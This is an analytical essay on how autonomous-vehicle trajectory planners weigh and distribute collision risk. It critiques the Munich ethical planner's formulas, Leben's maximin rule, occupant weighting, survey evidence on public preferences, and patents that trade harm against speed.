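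The equality term can also improve the score when someone is made worse off. If the other driver's risk in option 1 rises from 0 to 0.01 and the other two people's risks stay the same, the average rises by 0.0033 but the inequality falls by 0.0067. With equal weights the score improves, even though one person is in more danger and nobody is in less. Philosophers call this levelling down. With one risk per person, it can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight on the average. The survey weights are well below that ratio, but *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* uses equal weights, which are above it.

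Geisslinger corrects another distortion in the equality term. The vehicle calculates its own risk of colliding with everyone around it, but for each other road user it calculates only the risk of a collision with itself. If five cars each share a risk of 0.01 with the vehicle, its combined risk is about 0.05 while each of theirs appears to be 0.01. An equality rule would treat the vehicle as overburdened and shift risk to the others. His thesis therefore compares the risks from each possible collision separately instead of using the vehicle's combined risk. This removes the distortion, but the rule no longer equalises each road user's total risk. That total would include the risk that other cars pose to each other, which the method leaves out because it assumes that the vehicle's path does not affect it.

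The worst-harm term ignores probability, which is a weakness because the planner's predictions almost never rule a collision out. The bell curve around each predicted position never falls to zero, and Geisslinger notes that it assigns a small probability even to collisions that could not happen. The term could therefore make the vehicle slow down for a pedestrian behind a barrier.

### The discount for responsibility

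The planner's fourth term reduces the weight of people who helped cause the danger. Each road user has a responsibility r, from 0 to just under 1. To find it, the planner calculates a reachable set, which is the area a road user could reach by a given moment within the limits of physics and the traffic rules. If a cyclist could reach the point of collision only by running a red light, that point lies outside her reachable set and the planner assigns her responsibility. A driver who could hit another vehicle from behind also has some responsibility, and every motor vehicle has a little because of its mass. The developers leave the exact values open.

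The preprint of *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* defines the discount as J_R = Σ r_i R_i and subtracts it with the weight w_B. (The combined formula actually prints J_B a second time, but the text makes clear that J_R belongs there.) The average-risk term divides each person's risk by n, whereas the discount does not. As printed, the two together therefore give person i's risk a weight of

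w_B × (1/n − r_i)

which is negative if r_i is greater than 1/n. Suppose the cyclist in option 1 has a responsibility of 0.5. With three people, her weight is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and raising her risk from 0.08 to 0.14 improves these two terms by 0.01. The vehicle would have a reason to drive closer to her. With ten people nearby, a responsibility of just over 0.1 would be enough.

Geisslinger's thesis divides the discount by n as well. The weight becomes w_B × (1 − r_i)/n, which is positive for every permitted value of r. He explains that without such a limit the vehicle might deliberately endanger the responsible person, which would amount to punishment. The preprint's text describes the same intention, so the missing division is most likely a slip in the formula. The omission did not affect the preprint's simulation results, because those tests left responsibility out.

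The corrected discount does not fully solve the problem, because the equality term can still count against a responsible person. With the survey weights and one risk per person, the person with the lowest risk in the scene still has a negative total weight if their responsibility, r, is above about 0.55. Limiting r to about 0.5 would prevent this.

The planner may also assign responsibility to the wrong person. In one of Geisslinger's examples, a car behaves oddly because its driver is reacting to another car that the automated vehicle cannot detect. The planner might then give that driver's safety less weight, although he was driving sensibly.

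### What happened in the simulations

The developers tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others built by hand to be dangerous. Because the hand-built scenarios are hard, the results do not represent ordinary traffic. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning programs in the two phases solved only 36% and 50% of their scenarios. The other road users follow fixed courses, so the automated vehicle always has to be the one to avoid a collision, and Geisslinger leaves out the responsibility term for this reason.

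The preprint compares an ethical planner, which gives its principles equal weights, with a selfish one, which minimises only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. The ethical planner shifted risk from vulnerable road users to the vehicle. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the standard planner was the worst for everybody, and vulnerable road users still bore more risk than the vehicle under the ethical planner. The shift was weaker in the simulated accidents, where total harm to road users outside the vehicle was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

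In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and ran each principle alone. The table shows the total harm in the accidents that occurred, on a scale where 1 equals one serious injury that is certain to happen. The figures for people in other vehicles come from subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to everyone outside the automated vehicle.

| Planner | Automated vehicle | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
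| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Risk-blind | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91 compared with the selfish planner. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the automated vehicle, whose own harm rose by 0.51. But harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice as much, so they bore most of the shifted harm.

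The plain utilitarian planner had the lowest total harm and did nearly as well for vulnerable road users as the combined planner (1.58 compared with 1.50). Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore came from counting other people's risk at all, and the extra principles added little. Using the equality principle alone reduced harm to vulnerable road users to 0.89, the lowest figure in the table, but raised the total by more than a third.

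The planner that minimised only the worst harm did badly for every group, including the people such a rule is supposed to protect. One cause is that it avoids grave but very unlikely collisions by risking more likely ones. Another may be that it favours lower speeds. Geisslinger found that the worst-harm term was the only ethical term noticeably correlated with the planner's speed cost, since harm depends heavily on speed. A vehicle that slows down to make every possible crash milder is at a disadvantage in a simulation where the driver behind never brakes.

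These differences are based on few accidents. The reduction of 1.91 equals about two certain serious injuries in 2,000 scenarios, and the gap of 0.08 between the combined and the utilitarian planner could easily be chance. The vehicle's own harm is also inflated, because only it can hit walls and road edges; the other road users follow fixed courses. The planned paths usually differed very little, but in some scenarios the positions planned under two principles were more than ten metres apart after two seconds. Tests of aggregation rules would be more informative if they focused on those scenarios.

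The developers' code repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, includes settings for all three planners, so anyone can rerun the main comparison. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) added a term for total risk to the Munich planner. Total harm in 2,000 scenarios fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. They suggest that the weight on the new term may be responsible. Critics of summing harm would predict this pattern, but the experiment cannot confirm their prediction because Wei and Wang also changed the network that predicts other people's movements.

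Their new term is meant to apply only when the total risk exceeds a limit. As printed, the limit is that same total divided by a count of risks, so the total exceeds it in any scene with more than one such risk, and the term is in practice a plain sum. They also report 22.35 for the original planner, while Geisslinger reports 15.21 with the survey weights. That gap is much larger than the gap between his ethical and selfish planners, so both sets of totals are weak evidence of how a vehicle would perform outside the test that produced them.

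Aggregation can happen during training instead of on the road. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, trained a driving agent on a composite ethical risk cost. Such an agent learns from the combined cost, so a term that rewards levelling down could give the agent a hidden preference for it.

### Principles without their theories

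Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticise the Munich planner for taking principles out of their context and combining them even though they can conflict. They cite two books from medical ethics, which has long had a similar dispute. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress balance four principles case by case. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser object that principles give no guidance when they conflict if no theory connects them.

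The worst-harm term applies a principle outside its original context. The planner's developers trace it to the American political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, partly because they would have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any particular one. A vehicle has at least a rough estimate of the probability of each collision, so Rawls's reason for ignoring probabilities does not apply to it. He was also writing about basic institutions, not single manoeuvres.

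Conflict between principles is less damaging in itself. People also care about both total harm and its distribution, and a weighted score at least shows how much of one the vehicle will give up for the other. The Munich design is damaged because γ, which the developers set to match ranges, can settle a conflict that should be left to the weights.

In his thesis, Geisslinger defends the planner as an engineer's first proposal that improves on existing software, not as a complete theory. He argues that any principle used alone gives unacceptable results in some cases. He also reports that for 80.6% of his participants, some mix of the three principles fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers.

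That is decent evidence that the three principles describe how people judge such choices, but participants disagreed on how to mix them. The weight they gave to worst harm varied by about 85 percentage points. Few participants may therefore have wanted a planner based on the mean, which Geisslinger accepts is a compromise rather than a consensus.

### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben, later an examiner of Geisslinger's thesis, wanted to replace the sum. His proposal, in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), has three steps.

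1. The vehicle estimates each person's probability of survival under each action.
2. It treats the choice as one for a self-interested person in a fair bargaining position, which Rawls called the original position.
3. Leben assumes that such a person would use maximin, so the vehicle takes the action under which the lowest probability of survival is highest.

Leben's rule differs from the Munich planner's, although both are called maximin. Suppose the risks in the earlier example are probabilities of death. The worst-off person in option 1 is the cyclist, who has a 92% chance of survival. In option 2 everyone has at least a 96% chance, so Leben's algorithm chooses option 2. The Munich term favours option 1 because it compares only how bad a collision would be, which is 0.5 in option 1 and 0.8 in option 2. Leben's version is more sensible for driving because it gives little weight to unlikely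 harms. Because the two rules differ, the poor simulation results for the worst-harm planner do not count against Leben's.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben defends maximin more broadly. He thinks moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that engineers should work on that problem directly instead of imitating the moral psychology that evolved to deal with it. On his account, Rawls's approach leads to maximin.

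Keeling argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that there is reason to reject Leben's answer to how a vehicle should distribute unavoidable risks. Geisslinger reports a criticism from the literature that maximin gives undue weight to the claims of the worst-off. Suppose one action gives a single pedestrian a 50% chance of dying, and another gives ten pedestrians a 49% chance each. Maximin chooses the second because its worst-off person is one percentage point better off, even though expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 4.9. Summing expected harm avoids this result, and anyone who wants to keep maximin has to explain why so small a gain for one person should outweigh so large a loss for nine others.

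Leben's assumption about self-interest is also open to doubt. Someone equally likely to be the occupant, the cyclist or the other driver would have an average risk of 0.03 in option 1 and 0.037 in option 2. If she only wanted to survive, she would choose option 1, as a utilitarian would. The economist John Harsanyi started from a similar position and used this kind of reasoning to argue for average utility. A person would choose maximin instead only if she were extremely cautious or did not trust the probabilities. Distrust is a fair reason when the detector is poor, but it is at least as good a reason to improve the estimates.

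Maximin does not solve the helmet problem either. The worst outcome is less severe if the vehicle hits the helmeted rider, so Leben's algorithm chooses to hit him, as minimising total harm would, and creates the same incentive to ride without a helmet. This is a problem for a rule whose main appeal is that it helps self-interested people cooperate.

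## How much the vehicle's own occupants count

A plain sum of expected harm treats the people inside the vehicle like anyone outside it. A designer can change this with a single number, the occupant weight w:

score = w × (expected harm to the occupants) + (expected harm to everyone else)

When w is 1, the occupants count the same as other people. The vehicle favours its occupants when w is above 1 and other people when it is below 1. The selfish version of the Munich planner ignores other people's risk, which amounts to an infinitely large w.

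### Where the choice flips

Suppose a vehicle with one occupant must either hit two pedestrians, with an expected harm of 0.3 each, or steer into a wall, with an expected harm of 0.4 to the occupant (all invented figures). If occupant harm is multiplied by a weight w, hitting the pedestrians scores 0.6 and hitting the wall scores 0.4w, so the vehicle steers into the wall as long as w is below 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If both collisions were certain to kill everyone exposed, the threshold would be 2. With the original harm figures and a second, equally exposed occupant, the wall scores 0.8w and the threshold falls to 0.75, so even a vehicle that weights everyone equally (w = 1) would hit the pedestrians.

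In ordinary traffic, even a small extra weight on harm to occupants can change the vehicle's choice. In the example of passing a cyclist, holding the lane caused the cyclist an expected harm of 15 per million passes, while crossing the line caused 2 to the cyclist and 8 to the occupant. If occupant harm is multiplied by a weight w, crossing scores 2 + 8w, which exceeds 15 once w is above about 1.6, and the vehicle then holds its lane. A weight of 2, which a manufacturer might consider a mild preference for its customers, would therefore raise the cyclist's expected harm from 2 to 15 per million passes.

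The occupant's weight matters much less in dramatic cases. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* describes a bus that has swerved into an automated car's lane on a cliffside road. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of taking all 31 people on board over the edge. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% risk of death. Counting only deaths, the expected toll is about 28 if the car keeps going and 0.1 if it hits the wall, so the occupant's weight would have to be well over 200 for the car to keep going. Public debate concentrates on cases like this one, but a moderate occupant weight would mostly affect cases where the expected harms are close, such as the cyclist's.

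### One collision, two risks

To weight its occupants against other road users, the software needs an estimate of each side's risk. Many planners estimate only the automated vehicle's own risk, or assume that both parties to a collision face the same risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* gives two reasons why the risks differ. First, a collision can injure one side more severely. If the front of one car hits the driver's door of another, the people behind the door are usually hurt more badly. Second, one side may be less certain of the other's position. An automated vehicle moving through another driver's blind spot may be tracking that driver accurately, while the driver does not know where it is.

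The paper therefore estimates two risks for every other road user o. R(e←o) is the risk to the automated vehicle from a collision with o, and R(o←e) is the risk to o from the same collision. It combines them into three alternative costs:

- **Egoistic:** J_e = (w_R / N) Σ γ R(e←o)
- **Altruistic:** J_a = (w_R / N) Σ γ R(o←e)
- **Collective:** J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

The sums run over all N other road users and all the time steps the vehicle plans ahead. The factor γ adjusts each risk for how far ahead it lies, and w_R weights risk against keeping to the intended route and speed. The altruistic cost corresponds to an occupant weight of 0 and the collective cost to a weight of 1, except that the formulas do not include the number of people in each vehicle.

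The researchers simulated 683 scenarios: 547 hand-built T-junctions, 71 hand-built merges and 65 scenes recorded on the US-101 highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two, assuming that other road users had low, moderate or high uncertainty about what the automated vehicle would do.

In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic vehicle turned left before another car reached the junction, while the altruistic and collective vehicles stopped to let the car pass. In one merging scenario, the collective vehicle accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well. When they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

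Compared with the egoistic vehicle, the collective one reduced every other road user's risk cost by 8.4% to 22.3%, while its own rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. It still made similar progress, travelling an average distance within 2% of the egoistic vehicle's in all three groups of scenarios. The altruistic vehicle had the highest total risk, because it took on far more risk itself without consistently making other people much safer than the collective vehicle did. At the T-junctions, it was on average slightly closer to the nearest other vehicle than the egoistic vehicle was.

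The collective vehicle was bound to do better on total risk, because it is designed to minimise it. The size of the exchange is more informative, but it depends on several assumptions. The researchers assumed that other road users do not react to the automated vehicle, and they set uncertainty by hand, at the same level for all of those users in a scene. They measured severity by kinetic energy, adjusted in a way that makes the two sides' risks more alike, so the results mostly reflect unequal uncertainty rather than unequal injury. They expect a better severity model to widen the gap. The scenarios involve other vehicles, so the percentages may not apply to pedestrians and cyclists.

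It is also debatable whether another driver's uncertainty belongs in a calculation of harm. If an automated car is safely clear of a driver who has not noticed it, his ignorance does not make an injury more likely unless it changes how he drives. Real drivers do swerve when a car appears from their blind spot, and being frightened is itself a harm, so the extra caution is sensible. But the simulated drivers cannot swerve, so part of the 8.4% to 22.3% may be a fall in the risk that other drivers would estimate, with no matching fall in injuries.

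### What people approve of and what they would buy

Even if a weight of 1 is fairer, people may not want to ride in a vehicle that uses it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested this in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in 2015. In most of the scenarios, a car had to kill either its passenger or some pedestrians. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their 2016 paper with annotations.

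Participants approved of sacrifice in principle. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), their median answer for how cars should behave was 85. In the second survey, which varied the number of pedestrians, approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one. Someone who valued the two lives equally would have no preference, so the low figure suggests either an occupant weight above 1 or a reluctance to let the car swerve at all.

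When participants imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers was 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for one that minimised casualties. In another survey, participants divided 100 points between algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in participants' own cars.

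Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because most people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each has a personal reason to ride in one that does not. Governments often solve such dilemmas by regulation, but participants disliked that too. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when a car could save ten people. The median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

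These answers came from paid online participants who were not choosing a real car, and even the protective car scored only 50. A commentary with the same title as the original paper, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the questions do not fully capture willingness to buy. It proposes asking people separately what they would buy and what they would want others to buy.

Later experiments have mostly supported the finding on approval. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose to save the pedestrians, though the perceived risk of injury affected their choice. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues found that people who took the passenger's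 point of view were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's, but most of those taking the passenger's view still favoured sacrificing the passenger. Neither experiment shows what people would buy, so the evidence for a gap between approving and buying comes mainly from the original surveys.

*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* used the 182 responses from the first survey to set how courteous its simulated vehicles were. The responses are poorly suited to this, because an opinion about killing one passenger or ten pedestrians is little guide to how much a vehicle should slow down for a merging car.

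### Accepting a risk instead of a certain death

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl studied a choice much closer to ordinary driving. Each of 1,807 people in Germany saw one picture of an automated car between two other road users and moved the car left or right with a slider. Moving closer to one side raised the small chance of a collision there, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision, so it was the safest for anyone inside the car.

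Participants moved the car away from whichever vehicle carried more people, and did so about as much when they imagined being the car's passenger as when the car was empty. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted regression lines put the empty car about 11 steps from the middle of a 99-step slider and the occupied car about 8. The difference between the two lines is not statistically significant.

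A rough calculation converts these positions into an occupant weight, w. Suppose the chance of hitting either side rises exponentially as the gap shrinks, and the best position for an empty car is 11 steps from the middle. With a passenger on board, the harm is 5 + w from hitting the fuller car and 1 + w from hitting the other. The best position is then about 7.5 steps from the middle if w is 1, and about 2 steps if w is 10. The participants' 8 steps fit a weight near 1. The data are too noisy to exclude a weight of 0, but they make a weight as high as 10 unlikely.

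Misunderstanding probably does not explain the result. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle was the safest position for them. The main study also excluded anyone who failed either of two control questions. According to the preprint of *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, only 1,807 of 4,104 people passed, so the answers may not represent people who found the task confusing.

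The researchers suggest that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, just as someone may enter a burning building to rescue a child if there is a chance of getting out alive. This is plausible, but the two sets of studies also used different questions. In the slider study, people indicated where they thought the car should drive, and Bonnefon and colleagues had also found support for sacrifice when they asked moral questions of that kind. They found reluctance when they asked about buying, which the slider study did not cover. Participants in the slider study also faced no danger, and the researchers propose repeating it with participants who lose money whenever their car crashes.

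People outside Germany also look beyond the number of collisions. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident.

*Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) considers whether vehicles could ease the dilemma by choosing at random between sacrificing and protecting their user, who would then keep some chance of survival. Randomising could cause many more deaths. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, an even chance gives 5.5 expected deaths, compared with 1 if the vehicle always sacrifices the passenger. Randomising is also less attractive in ordinary driving, where the passenger already has a good chance of survival.

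### One setting for everyone

If each owner could choose the occupant weight, the social dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma like the one about helmets. Suppose everyone travels alone, and in each forced choice a vehicle must sacrifice either its own occupant or two people in other vehicles. Each person is then twice as likely to be one of those two people as to be the occupant of the deciding vehicle. The table gives one person's risk of death as a multiple of the chance of being that occupant.

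| This person's vehicle | All others minimise deaths | All others protect their occupants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimises deaths | 1 | 3 |
| Protects its occupant | 0 | 2 |

The protective setting lowers this person's risk by 1, whatever other people choose. If everyone therefore chooses it, each has a risk of 2 instead of 1. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes a similar argument by Gogoll and Müller. They add that even people with moral intentions would eventually switch to the protective setting, because they would see selfish drivers taking advantage of them. They conclude that the state should prescribe one setting for all automated cars, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

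The argument is attractive because it appeals to self-interest and does not require anyone to be a utilitarian. But it assumes that people are about equally likely to be on either side. Someone who always drives alone among full cars would always be outnumbered, so the mandatory setting would never favour him, whereas a protective car would save him when its own setting determined the outcome. Pedestrians, who have no setting to choose, can only gain from a mandate that stops vehicles from putting their occupants first.

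Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the owner's survival, and that a mandatory one does the same to whomever the state's rule sacrifices and also replaces each person's moral judgement with an official one. He says a democratic vote would not remove these objections, because a majority can be wrong. He instead proposes a vehicle with no rules for choosing one life over another. Such a vehicle would not explicitly compare victims, but it would still need policies for braking and for how much room to leave on each side, and those policies also put some people at more risk than others.

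Bonnefon and colleagues raise the practical objection that a mandate for impartial cars could put buyers off, and that the deaths from delaying a safer technology could outnumber the lives the mandate saves. To use invented figures, suppose automated cars that favour their occupants would prevent 500 deaths a year in some country, and impartial ones would prevent 505. If the mandate delayed the introduction of automated cars by a year, the five extra lives saved each year would take 100 years to offset the 500 deaths caused by the delay.

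This argument depends on whether the delay would occur. The main evidence that it would is the fall in the likelihood of buying from 59 to 21, and the researchers warn that attitudes so early in a public debate may not last. Their survey also described a car that would knowingly kill its passenger, whereas a regulator could require cars to weigh the everyday risks to occupants and other road users equally, without mentioning sacrifice.

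Berkey doubts that society has to choose between favouring occupants and having no automated cars. He argues that people should be willing to buy these cars even without special protection if they learn how much safer the cars are overall. He offers no evidence that they would, but a simple calculation supports his argument. If an automated car halves its occupant's risk from 100 to 50, an increase of 8%, as in the collective simulations, raises it only to 54, still far below the risk of 100 that a buyer would face by refusing the car.

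### What manufacturers owe to people outside

Berkey argues that manufacturers have a duty of fairness to people who never buy their products. Automated and human-driven vehicles will share the roads for years, and he expects the automated ones to belong mostly to wealthier people at first. If those vehicles always put their occupants first, they would push risk onto people who cannot afford one. His principle of Fair Risk Distribution requires vehicles to spread road risks as equally as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to, such as reducing total harm.

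Between people in different vehicles, this comes close to an occupant weight of 1. Berkey considers the argument that occupants should count for more because people who switch to automated cars make the roads safer for everybody, and so might deserve a larger share of the benefit. He would accept this argument if automated cars cost no more than ordinary ones, because people who kept driving themselves would then be choosing to endanger others. He rejects it while access depends on wealth, so on his view the permissible weight could rise as prices fall.

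When the other people at risk are pedestrians or cyclists, he suggests something closer to a weight below 1 for the occupants, because pedestrians and cyclists put other people in little or no danger. He says it may be wrong for a car to swerve into a single pedestrian even to protect several occupants from very serious harm. This is hard to reconcile with the priority he gives to reducing total harm, which would sometimes favour the swerve. Public support for the idea is also uncertain. In the slider study, people gave a cyclist only marginally more room than a car with one person in it, but every collision in the study was fatal, which removed the usual reason to be careful around cyclists.

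Another of Berkey's cases shows how a vehicle can favour its occupants even at a weight of 1. An automated SUV cannot brake in time to avoid a small car stopped across its lane with two people inside. It can steer into a concrete wall, with a 30% risk of serious injury and a 2% risk of death for its one occupant. Or it can swerve across the other lane, which would probably leave the occupant unhurt but has a 70% chance of making an oncoming truck hit the small car. That crash would have a 90% chance of killing both people in the car. Swerving therefore gives 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.26 expected deaths, compared with 0.02 for the wall.

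The SUV itself would probably hit nobody, so a planner that counts only its own vehicle's collisions would give the swerve an excellent score. The Munich planner and the collective planner both work this way, since their design assumes that the vehicle's movements do not change the risks other road users pose to each other. Correcting this would require predicting how the truck driver reacts, which is difficult, but without that prediction the function leaves out the harm from collisions between other road users that an automated vehicle can cause while escaping unharmed.

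Manufacturers could object that they already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants and endanger people in smaller cars. Berkey replies that this is troubling too, and that people overlook it partly because making a product safer for its buyer usually harms no one else. He also thinks a single firm can do little once its competitors sell such vehicles. He therefore holds that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell automated cars that systematically prioritise their occupants, but that once one firm has done so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow.

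The permission to follow competitors is the weakest part of Berkey's account. It assumes that customers whom one firm turns away would all buy a car elsewhere that favours its occupants just as much, and some of them might not. It also lets the least scrupulous firm determine how well everyone outside the vehicle is protected. Berkey does not expect many firms to show restraint, and would prefer a law that forbids vehicles from systematically prioritising their occupants and requires them to roughly minimise harm.

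Patents give some idea of what companies have considered. According to *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a series of patents by Google and later Waymo describes a vehicle that scores actions much as Goodall's function does and explicitly counts risks to others, such as pedestrians. Google's patent on moving away from a large truck towards a smaller car also covers giving vulnerable road users more room.

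The patents leave open how large the penalty for each bad outcome should be and who decides. If engineers made the penalty for injuring a passenger twice the penalty for the same injury to a pedestrian, the occupant weight would be 2, even if nothing in the software was labelled that way. A patent also describes what a company might build, and its cars may behave differently. An outsider could look for a hidden weight by measuring how much room the same model of car leaves cyclists when it is empty and when it carries a passenger. If everyone counts equally, adding one passenger should reduce the gap by a predictable amount. A larger reduction would suggest that the passenger counts for more than the cyclist.

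## How harm is traded against speed and comfort

A vehicle that minimised only expected harm would stay parked, because driving adds risk and its utility function would give no value to travel time. Any function that gets a vehicle to its destination must therefore accept some expected injury in exchange for saving time. Designers seldom state this exchange rate, but anyone who knows the function's weights can calculate it. The rate also affects fairness, because the occupants get most of the time saved while people outside the vehicle bear much of the added risk.

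### Reading the rate off the weights

In the example of passing a cyclist, crossing the centre line caused an expected harm of 10 per million passes, counting a death as 1. Suppose that waiting behind the cyclist causes an expected harm of 2 per million, through rear-end collisions, but takes 20 seconds longer, and that a programmer gives expected harm a weight of 1,000 and each second of delay a weight of 0.001.

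- Crossing the line scores 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.010.
- Waiting scores 1,000 × 0.000002 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.022.

The vehicle crosses. Dividing the second weight by the first shows that one second of delay counts as much as a millionth of a death, so a death counts as much as a million seconds of delay, or about 12 days. Few people would defend that figure, but it is hard to spot in a weight of 0.001.

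Official American values imply a very different rate. Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, a set of lecture slides, lists the 2015 figures: $14.10 for an hour of local travel and $9.6 million for a statistical life. At those values a death counts as much as 680,000 hours of delay, or about 78 years. The 20 seconds are worth 8 cents, while the extra harm from crossing costs $77, so the vehicle should wait unless it is holding up nearly a thousand people. (The collision figures are invented and probably far too high, but the calculation works the same way with lower ones.)

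The value assigned to time can bias a car's decisions. According to the slides, the official value is a percentage of income. If a manufacturer adjusted it to each owner's income, a rich owner's car would put other people at more risk to save the same minute. A utility function may also count only the occupants' time. For example, stopping for a pedestrian at the kerb might delay two occupants by five seconds each and save the pedestrian a 30-second wait. This saves 20 seconds overall, but the function would count only the ten seconds lost.

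Sometimes a rule sets the trade-off between harm and speed implicitly, without assigning a weight to either. A legal doctrine in the United States requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see. According to research that Goodall cites, an automated vehicle needs a following distance of 2.21 to 2.63 seconds if the vehicle ahead might not stop for an obstacle, and a lane then carries 1,367 vehicles an hour. If the software is allowed to assume that the vehicle ahead will stop, 0.29 to 0.88 seconds is enough, and the lane carries 4,108 vehicles an hour. Whoever chooses the assumption is therefore trading crash risk against road capacity.

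The score usually accounts for comfort by penalising acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Braking hard for a pedestrian who might step out always incurs this penalty, while the collision it would prevent is only possible. If the penalty for hard braking equals the penalty for a collision risk of 0.001, the vehicle will not brake hard to reduce a pedestrian's risk by 0.0005.

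### The prices in a Google patent

Goodall's slides also mention a patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), for a method that weighs the risk of a manoeuvre against the value of a better view. In the patent's example, a car has stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car could move into the left-hand lane to see the light better, and the patent lists what might go wrong if it did.

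| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Being hit from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Being hit by the truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Losing information from the camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Losing information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
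| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 0% or 100% | 0 or 50 |

Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points. Moving raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 points. If no right turn is planned, the penalties add up to 8, so the manoeuvre scores 30 − 8 = 22. This is above the example's threshold of 10, and the car moves. If the car needs to turn right, the penalties add up to 58, so the manoeuvre scores −28 and the car stays where it is.

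The penalties favour pedestrians, since hitting one counts five times as much as being hit by an oncoming vehicle. But they still allow the car to accept substantial risk to pedestrians for speed and comfort. Spoiling a right turn carries a 50-point penalty, the same as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. With no turn planned, the car would still change lanes for a better view even if the chance of hitting a pedestrian were almost 13 times higher, at about 1 in 7,700.

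Teller and Lombrozo give the numbers only as an illustration. Neither this patent nor Waymo's later patent of the same title (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022) shows what software a vehicle runs. Goodall comments that the calculation in the original patent should also account for uncertainty. This matters because an estimate of 0.001% could easily be wrong by a factor of 13.

### The same risk in a crowd

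The Munich planner includes a term for average risk, so how it weighs harm against speed and comfort depends on how many people the vehicle detects. Suppose a pedestrian has a risk of 0.01 and driving faster is worth 0.002 on the same scale. The next table leaves out the vehicle itself and the planner's other risk terms.

| People detected | Average risk | Total risk | Slows down if it averages | Slows down if it adds |
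| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, with a risk of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| The same person and 19 who are safe | 0.0005 | 0.01 | no | yes |
| Twenty, each with a risk of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | yes | yes |

Detecting 19 bystanders is enough to stop the averaging planner from slowing down. In the last row, 20 people are in danger, yet the average is the same as for one person. If driving faster were worth 0.05, the averaging planner would not slow down in any of these scenes, while a planner that adds would slow down for the 20 people.

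According to *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, dividing by the number of people nearby keeps the balance between the ethical principles the same however many there are. Multiplying the whole risk cost by that number before adding the cost of time would preserve the balance without making one person's risk count for less in a crowd.

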